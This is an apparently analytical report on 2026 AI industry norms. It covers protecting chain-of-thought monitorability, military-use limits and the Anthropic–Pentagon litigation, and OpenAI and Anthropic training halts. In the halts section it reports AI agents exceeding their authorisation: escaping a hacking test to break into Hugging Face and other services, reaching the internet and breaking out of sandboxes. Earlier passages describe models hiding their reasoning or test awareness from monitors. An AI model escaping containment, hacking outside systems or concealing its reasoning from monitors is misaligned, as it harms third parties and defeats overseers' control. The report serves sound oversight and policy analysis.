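The July 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues had about forty authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. They wrote as individuals, and none listed xAI or Microsoft as an employer. They asked developers to measure how well monitors can read their models' reasoning, publish the results in system cards, and consider those results when deciding whether to train or release a model. They did not ask for a ban on training the reasoning itself, and thought a developer might be justified in doing it if it made a model much safer and only slightly harder to monitor.

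The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, was the first to use the word "norms". Its January 2026 brief, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which has the same title as the earlier paper, recommends several "industry norms". One is that developers should, "all else equal", prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice". The brief adds that other considerations may override this advice, so a developer could train on reasoning without contradicting it.

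Companies have made statements of differing strength. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025, did not make clear whether the company had trained on the model's reasoning. Anthropic added a paragraph on 5 December to clarify that it had continued its practice of not doing so, according to the changelog in its *System Card* (2025). In September 2026 OpenAI stated that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, calls the ability to monitor models a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

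Google DeepMind's position is less definite. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) say their safety team helped bring about a "tentative industry consensus" that the chain of thought is worth preserving. The team has also developed a framework for judging when a company can safely train on it. This suggests Google DeepMind considers such training acceptable under some conditions, while OpenAI and Anthropic say they avoid it.

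### The lapses at Anthropic and OpenAI

In an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed its largest known lapse. A technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes. In some of these, the reasoning also reached preference models, which score answers by how much people would like them. According to Anthropic, the error affected only three kinds of task: operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of problems in science and mathematics. The same error had also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

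Anthropic said it did not know whether the error had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. It said the model had plausibly become somewhat better at keeping secrets or at reasoning without writing its thoughts down. Anthropic also disclosed a second exception to its practice, in which filters that could read the chain of thought had helped select some training examples taken from earlier models.

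*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, describes two earlier cases. A separate error had exposed reasoning in less than 0.01 per cent of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training, and Anthropic reported it in that model's system card. Claude Opus 4 had also been affected, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to keep reasoning out of training rewards. The practice of leaving it out, which Anthropic said in December 2025 it had "continued", may therefore have been less than a year old.

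Redwood Research thinks that a few hours' work could have exposed the larger error while Anthropic was training Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. If 8 per cent of episodes were affected, the chance of a random sample of 100 containing none of them would be well under one in a thousand. The chance of a sample that size including an episode affected by the smaller error was below 1 per cent. Even to find the larger error, the person checking would have needed to know what to look for. Redwood Research guesses that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake.

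OpenAI had a similar problem. After Anthropic's disclosure, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI then built a system to detect automatically when graders could see a model's reasoning, scanned its past training runs, and found that graders had seen the reasoning of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader that saw the reasoning had scored 1.5 per cent of the attempts.

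OpenAI investigated whether this had done any harm. It found that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that its measure of how well monitors could read the models stayed fairly constant. It also retrained a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the error and got the same result, but did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly accepts OpenAI's conclusion that serious damage was unlikely. The reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused.

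The remaining concern is that training may have taught the model to hide rare admissions. Suppose a model mentioned a dangerous goal in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only then. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal but otherwise reason as before, so OpenAI's overall measure would not change. The reviewer estimated about a 3 per cent chance that training had suppressed evidence of this kind.

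### Whether this is a convention

Judged by Jennings's three questions, the norm is strongest in its reason and weakest in its precedents. Anthropic and OpenAI both described the exposure as a mistake, published its extent and tried to determine how it had affected their models. Neither argued that it was free to grade the reasoning. By Hart's standard, this is better evidence that they accept the norm than a general statement of support would be, because both companies were accepting criticism of their own conduct.

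The known lapses at OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have come from error or confusion, so they are weak evidence of what either company would do if following the norm required a large sacrifice. No developer is publicly known to have given up a valuable improvement to keep a model's written reasoning out of training rewards. The norm looks like a new convention within the two companies. Across the industry it is still closer to advice, given the Frontier Model Forum's wording and Google DeepMind's more conditional approach.

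If OpenAI relies on readable reasoning to argue that its systems are safe, spoiling that reasoning weakens the argument. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's risk reports rely much less on readable reasoning, and thinks this is why protecting it was not a top priority at Anthropic.

### Who could detect a secret breach

An outsider would have little chance of detecting a deliberate breach. The code that calculates rewards is private, and customers often see only a summary of a model's reasoning. Publishing the full text would help researchers, but the Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend it. Companies that expected the public to read every line would be under pressure to train the reasoning to be presentable, which the norm is meant to prevent. Korbak and colleagues saw the same danger and made no recommendation either way.

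Published measurements help a little in detecting breaches. OpenAI has released tests of how well monitors can read a model's reasoning and added results to the system cards of several older models, including o3 and GPT-5. If other developers ran the same tests, a sudden fall in one company's scores would be a reason to check for a breach. But the fall could have another cause, and a breach that suppressed only rare admissions might not lower the scores.

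European officials will not necessarily learn more. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that the reports companies send to the AI Office under the EU's code of practice must include five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. These samples show how the model performed in tests, not what a grader saw during training months earlier, so officials would have to ask about that separately.

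The staff who run the training are best placed to detect a breach. Redwood Research suggests a test they could automate, which changes only the reasoning in a recorded attempt and checks whether the score changes. An outside evaluator working inside the company could run the same test with its permission. Without that access, outsiders have to trust the company's account. Redwood Research found that even OpenAI's detailed disclosure would not convince a reader who suspected the company of selecting its evidence. The disclosure omitted, for example, how much reinforcement learning OpenAI had done, which determines whether a very weak pressure could add up to a large effect. OpenAI treats that figure as commercially sensitive.

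### What a developer would gain by breaking it

Some of the gains from rewarding or penalising a model's written reasoning are ordinary product improvements. A developer can reward shorter reasoning, which saves computing power on every answer, or valid steps, which may make the model more accurate. It can also penalise offensive or embarrassing passages that might cause legal trouble or bad publicity if customers saw them. Staff could propose any of these without intending to hide misconduct.

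Keeping a model's reasoning readable can cost money in other ways too. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. But the smaller model uses more computing power to answer each question, so a company competing on price has a reason to avoid this approach. OpenAI calls the extra computing cost a "monitorability tax".

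A developer could also follow the norm and still lose its benefit by building a model that does more of its reasoning without words. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"*, covers reports that OpenAI had adopted a more efficient design of this kind, which passes intermediate results back through the model as long lists of numbers that nobody can yet read reliably. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company was committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable and that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Rivals who believed that OpenAI had given up readable reasoning for better performance might do the same, even if the reports were wrong.

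### If written reasoning is an unreliable guide

The main argument against protecting the chain of thought is that it may not show what a model is doing. Anthropic avoids training on the reasoning but says that reading it is not a reliable way to detect harmful intentions in general, and cites studies in which models left out unflattering information. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that tools for examining a model's internal activity found signs that Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29 per cent of transcripts, without writing this down. A developer that gave up useful training methods to protect such incomplete evidence might lose more than it gained.

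Korbak and colleagues warn that a firm commitment never to train on reasoning could rule out a better way of making models safe. Redwood Research adds that the norm cannot keep reasoning trustworthy by itself. Training a model to give acceptable answers can also change how it reasons, and new models trained on the output of older ones may inherit their faults.

Shah and Farquhar answer that the unreliable cases are mostly easy tasks, which a model can do without writing anything down. For a task that needs many steps, such as planning and concealing a sabotage, current models have to write down at least some of the work. Anthropic similarly, but more cautiously, says that if a subject doesn't appear legibly in Mythos Preview's reasoning, the model is probably not doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about it. On this view, a suspicious chain of thought is valuable evidence even though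 a clean one doesn't prove that a model is safe, and training on the chain of thought could destroy that evidence.

This answer depends on models still needing written reasoning for difficult work. OpenAI reported in 2026 that its newer models were becoming harder to monitor through their reasoning, and Pachocki expects this to continue as models become more capable. If it does, the case for the norm would weaken even if every developer followed it. A duty to disclose training on reasoning would hold up better than a ban, because a company could still do such training when it had a good safety argument, and everyone else would know to trust that model's reasoning less.

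## Limits on military use: Google's withdrawn pledge and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A customer notices at once when a supplier forbids some use of its product, whereas outsiders would struggle to detect a developer secretly training on its model's reasoning. Google and Anthropic both set limits on military use and came under pressure to drop them. Google removed its pledge in February 2025. Anthropic kept two restrictions in February 2026, and the American government responded by trying to cut it off from every federal agency and military contractor.

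### Google's pledge, 2018 to 2025

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. Most of Google's staff learned early in 2018 that their company was helping. About 4,000 of them signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. Google called the work non-offensive, but in June it told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year.

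Days later Pichai published a set of AI principles that listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. Google would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. The list might not have ruled out Maven, since the main purpose of software that labels objects in a video is not to injure people, even if an officer later uses the labels to choose a target.

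The principles influenced at least one expensive decision. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some required security certifications. Four years later it won a share of the successor contract.

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the list. The new principles promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but did not rule out any application. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together, including on national security. Google did not say that a customer had asked for the change. Its rivals had already moved in the same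 direction. OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024. That November, Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies, and Anthropic began offering them Claude through the software company Palantir.

Hassabis was well placed to object, because he and DeepMind's other founders had obtained a promise that the military would not use their technology when Google bought the company. Instead, in 2025 he helped announce that Google was removing its pledge. Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, controlled a majority of the votes in its parent company and did not publicly object either. Google had no outside ethics council to consult, because it had dissolved the one it set up in 2019 after little more than a week. Parul Koul, president of the Alphabet Workers Union, complained to Wired that Google had acted without asking employees or the public.

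No protest on the scale of 2018 followed. In 2024 Google had dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and nearly 200 DeepMind staff had asked the company, without success, to end its military contracts. Staff had less reason than in 2018 to think a protest would work. They also had only a change to a web page to protest against, rather than a single contract.

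### The two uses Anthropic refused

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the uncontested facts of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of national security models, under a looser usage policy than ordinary customers had. By January 2026 the policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. With these limits in place, the Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

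In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. Google's Gemini became the platform's first model that December. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. Language models sometimes act in ways their developers did not intend, which is more dangerous when they act with little supervision. The limit on weapons could be temporary because a better model might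 be reliable enough, but better models would only strengthen the objection to mass surveillance.

Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic proposed the limits because it knew how its models fail, not because it doubted the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the limits on the Pentagon's systems and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it was relying on the Pentagon to keep its word.

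### From ultimatum to blacklist

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department, which now calls itself the Department of War, to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, the day Anthropic's new safety policy, which dropped the promise to pause, took effect. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had ever raised them.

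He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

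Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence. On 2 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, wrote the memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. On 4 March Anthropic received formal notices under two procurement laws, and the same day Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreement on a new contract.

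Anthropic told the court that the measures, if they stood, would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon. It put the loss in 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers had contacted the company with doubts about working with it, and one partner had switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The forecast was Anthropic's own, though the government offered no evidence against it. An injunction in late March limited the damage before anyone could test the forecast. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026), an article about the filing, put the political danger in its headline, but investors still bought Anthropic's shares in November.

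### What rivals agreed to

Hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for classified work. Sam Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. But the terms OpenAI published allowed the Pentagon to use the models for all lawful purposes. They prohibited the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. Amodei told his staff the arrangement was "safety theater".

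Anthropic wanted its limits to apply even to uses the law permitted. OpenAI's initial terms largely restated existing rules, including Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite. After criticism from users and some of its own employees, OpenAI added a clause within days barring intentional use of its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI may have had more practical protection than Anthropic in one respect. It said it would run the models through its own cloud arrangements, keep control of its safety filters and involve staff with security clearances, which could help it detect a breach.

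xAI had agreed to all lawful uses in classified systems earlier that week, according to Axios, and is not known to have asked for exceptions.

Hundreds of employees at Anthropic's rivals Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their leaders to refuse the Pentagon's demands, as Anthropic had. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a legal brief supporting Anthropic that employees of the two companies filed in a personal capacity. In California, the judge cited a similar brief from 38 people who work on AI as evidence that the government's measures discouraged professional debate about AI's risks. The employees did not stop either company from supplying the Pentagon.

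### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic was challenging designations under two laws, so on 9 March it sued both in California and in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit). In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation before it, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during the U.S. war with Iran.

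On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond first. The restrictions had been in place for two years, and the Pentagon had recorded no supply chain concern in that time. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He first warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. When it became clear that Anthropic could not access models already on the Pentagon's systems, the government argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it.

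A month later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, an article on Mondaq, attributes much of the difference to the wording of the two laws.

| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
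| Who may pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier intend harm? | Yes | No |
| What prompted the designation | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term |
| Effect of the Pentagon's procedural errors | Enough to count against the designation | Harmless |
| Result | Struck down, with a permanent injunction | Upheld |

The different wording explains why one court required hostile intent and the other did not, but not why they disagreed about the Pentagon's motive, since both cases arose from the same events. The courts also interpreted particular incidents differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its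 terms. Lin considered what appear to be the same two incidents. In her account, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem; an unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation, but Amodei later confirmed the company had no objection.

The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes its view that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority's strongest argument is that a model refusing a task mid-operation endangers soldiers whatever its developer's motives. But Anthropic had stated its two limits openly and written them into its terms. That is hard to compare with secretly adding a fault. The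 dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Its supporters include Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit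 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court rehears the case, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work its contractors do for it. Other federal agencies may still use Claude.

### Who should decide which uses are acceptable

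Trump and Hegseth argued that military decisions belong to the elected commander-in-chief, not to "unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president, and Congress can tighten surveillance law, but neither can remove Anthropic's chief executive. If every supplier added its own limits, an officer might have to check several contracts before acting. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. They may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander could reasonably see it as a veto. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty when a supplier of critical technology "reserves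 control over lawful military uses".

Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for two purposes, but did not claim any power to stop it from pursuing them with another company's model. The government's argument is therefore a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin said the Pentagon was free to do, but a much weaker reason to tell contractors to stop using Claude for work unrelated to defence.

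The phrase "all lawful uses" also gives the customer more discretion than it appears to. The government usually decides first what the law allows, and may do so in secret when the work is classified. Courts and Congress may correct that decision later, but until then a supplier that has accepted the clause has no contractual ground for refusing.

### What kept the limits in place

Google could delete its pledge without anyone else's consent. Anthropic's limits were terms of its agreements, so the Pentagon had to ask the company to give them up, and Amodei had a definite demand to refuse. Lin protected Anthropic's right to argue for its limits in public without punishment, but neither a court nor the terms of the agreements could make the Pentagon remain a customer. Google's staff had more influence in 2018 than either company's staff had later, because Google needed the engineers who were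 objecting and could satisfy them by giving up one fairly small contract.

Anthropic's limits survived mainly because its leaders were willing to lose the business. The agreement was worth $200 million over two years, about half a per cent of the company's annual revenue in early 2026. The blacklist put far more business at risk, and Amodei refused to drop the limits after Hegseth had told him about it. Anthropic had just withdrawn its promise to pause, yet it kept these limits even though rivals were ready to take its place. The case for the limits depended less on what rivals did than the case for a pause, because Anthropic could keep Claude out of mass surveillance whatever other companies sold.

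The rivals' willingness to supply the Pentagon weakened the norm. Hegseth cited it against Anthropic at their meeting, and it meant that a refusal would deprive the Pentagon of one company's model but not of the capability. OpenAI still felt obliged to say that its contract contained similar limits, and it tightened the wording when critics doubted this, so it accepted that it owed the public some restraint. xAI's agreement suggests that the industry has no common rule. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, a developer considering similar limits will have to weigh losing both its own Pentagon contract and sales to other companies for their Pentagon work.

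## The halts of 2026: who stopped training and withheld a model

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI twice suspended training of its most advanced models and held back a model it had planned to release in October. Anthropic stopped some of its own tests and training that summer. There is no public evidence that a court or regulator ordered either company to stop. By then OpenAI had a committee with explicit power to halt the company's work on safety grounds, which it did not have when its directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. No public source shows that this committee made the decisions to suspend training or hold back the model.

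### The committee that can stop OpenAI

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the month in which Sutskever and Leike resigned. At first the committee could only advise, and OpenAI (2024) gave it 90 days to make recommendations to the full board. Altman was one of its four members, so he was helping to supervise his own decisions. He left that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The board also gave the committee the power, shared with the full board, to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the committee and the board had reviewed the safety assessment of o1, the company's first reasoning model, and would receive regular reports on later ones.

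Executives still make the ordinary decisions. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and the committee oversees their decisions. The leaders can reject the group's advice without the committee's prior consent, so the committee can intervene only if it learns of the rejection in time.

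When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept control of the business, now a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The committee belongs to the Foundation. According to Fried and Reiter, the Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can veto major transactions, and the committee can block any company "actions relating to safety and security". That wording is broad enough to cover a training run as well as a launch.

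The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, had reviewed the plan for about a year because state attorneys general supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general published the conditions for not objecting. The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not investors' returns. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings and must receive the safety information its directors receive. The Foundation had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including the chair, did not sit on the company's board. California obtained similar commitments. These promises are firmer than most in the industry because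 OpenAI made them to officials with legal authority over the charity, but the committee still judges when a danger is serious enough to act on.

The last condition was necessary because the two boards are almost the same. Fried and Reiter note that the Foundation put all but one of its own directors on the company's board. Bret Taylor chairs both boards, and Altman sat on both at the time of the restructuring. If the company's directors voted to restart a training run that the committee thought unsafe, the committee could block it. If the directors resisted, the Foundation could replace them, but most of the Foundation's directors would be voting to remove themselves from the company's board. The Foundation also owned about a quarter of the company, so a long halt that lowered the company's value would leave the Foundation with less money to give away.

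The overlap has the advantage that guardians who sit on the company's board hear what its directors hear, whereas Anthropic's trustees depend on management to notify them.

The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and former Anthropic trustee, to its board and to the committee. He will observe the company's board without a vote. Delaware required two Foundation directors who are not also company directors, and he and Kolter now fill those places. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and has evaluated advanced models for the American government, which gives him more experience of the technical problem than most of the people responsible for protecting either company's mission.

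### Five halts

| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | How long | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Its agents broke into Hugging Face | Internal runs in which advanced models could execute code or reach the internet | Varied by project | Delayed research |
| OpenAI, August | The break-in, and signs that the Astra model was a critical hacking risk | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Delayed research and permanent monitoring costs |
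| OpenAI, September | A research model got onto the internet | Training of the most capable models, and internal use of them with tools | 11 days | Delayed research |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its authorisation in tests | A release planned for October | No new date given | Sales of an improved model |
| Anthropic, summer | Claude broke into three organisations during tests | External cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Delayed research and testing |

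Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks, escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated in August and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, out of some 1,200 that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. It thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

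OpenAI then stopped internal runs in which its advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code and reviewed projects one at a time before letting them resume.

On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, the model it was preparing to release, might have reached the framework's critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cites the break-in and this finding as reasons for a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs continued. OpenAI disclosed in a September post on the path to Astra's release that the largest planned run had stayed on hold until 28 August.

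OpenAI wrote that stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Some of the expense is permanent, because automated monitors now check training runs, evaluations and other work in which advanced models use tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitors need about a fifth as much computing power as the work they check. When they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule lets staff on duty stop some work without first persuading an executive that the danger is real.

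The August pause did not prevent Astra's launch, which began on 3 September. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much computing power. A company short of computing power may lose less by pausing training, since it can use some of the idle chips to serve customers.

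The next pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and stopped using them internally with tools. Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, instead reports that the pause followed OpenAI's disclosure that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by getting into government websites without authorisation. OpenAI's later statements support the configuration error as the immediate cause, but the company disclosed the government cases at about the same time, so an outsider could easily have connected them to the pause.

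The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI ended the pause and resumed training on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they succeeded. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said the agents had used previously unknown software flaws to "escape sandboxes, move between systems, and reach the live internet". OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route that agents could trivially use to get online while hiding from its monitors.

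OpenAI had promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and it decided for itself when it had met that condition. METR and Redwood Research had reviewed its systems in a pilot earlier in the year. On 22 October they reported several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

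OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported the decision. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done. Jain said that a model that gives up at obstacles is less useful, but one that keeps trying may get past a barrier it should have respected. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less often than earlier models, so the quality that worried OpenAI was closely related to one that customers would pay for. CBS News describes a decision not to release the model, while Beaumont calls it a delay. OpenAI could still sell the existing Astra, so it lost only the income from an upgrade.

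Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. In a 31 August post about its alignment and security work, it announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Press reports and company statements attribute these decisions to OpenAI or Anthropic as a company. Altman announced the August pause, and Jain explained the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's published explanation of the August pause does not mention the board, the Foundation or the Safety and Security Committee, and no source shows any of them ordering a halt or approving the restart on 1 October. The committee may have discussed the halts and the restart, because OpenAI had promised it regular reports. But outsiders can't tell whether it insisted on stopping or heard about the decision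 afterwards, and the same is true of Anthropic's board and trust.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

On 17 August, the day before OpenAI announced its slowdown, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the report, OpenAI had divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams, and described the change as streamlining before a planned share sale. Nobody appeared to have lost their job.

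An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Constantin had first written up the story without asking OpenAI for comment, then added the denial and noted that the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report.

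In both accounts, separate people are responsible for separate dangers, but the accounts differ on whether those people still make up a team. This could matter in a launch decision, because a single team can add up a model's risks and argue that the launch as a whole is unwise, while specialists might each conclude that the risk in their own field is barely acceptable. OpenAI would presumably answer that Jain can add up the risks. The decision six weeks later not to release GPT-6.1 Astra gives that answer some support, since Jain's staff work on safety.

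Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its written rules, the Preparedness Framework, at the same time. The company said the existing text was too narrow for what it was now seeing, because OpenAI needed safeguards throughout training as well as at release. That is a good reason to revise it, but it meant OpenAI was changing both its rules and the arrangements for applying them in the same weeks that it most needed to show it followed them.

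### Attempts to make restraint common

OpenAI's leaders said they wanted rivals to join them. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reports that when Altman announced the August pause, he wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". In September he discussed with staff whether OpenAI could coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui, relaying a Bloomberg report, adds that agreement might be difficult to reach.

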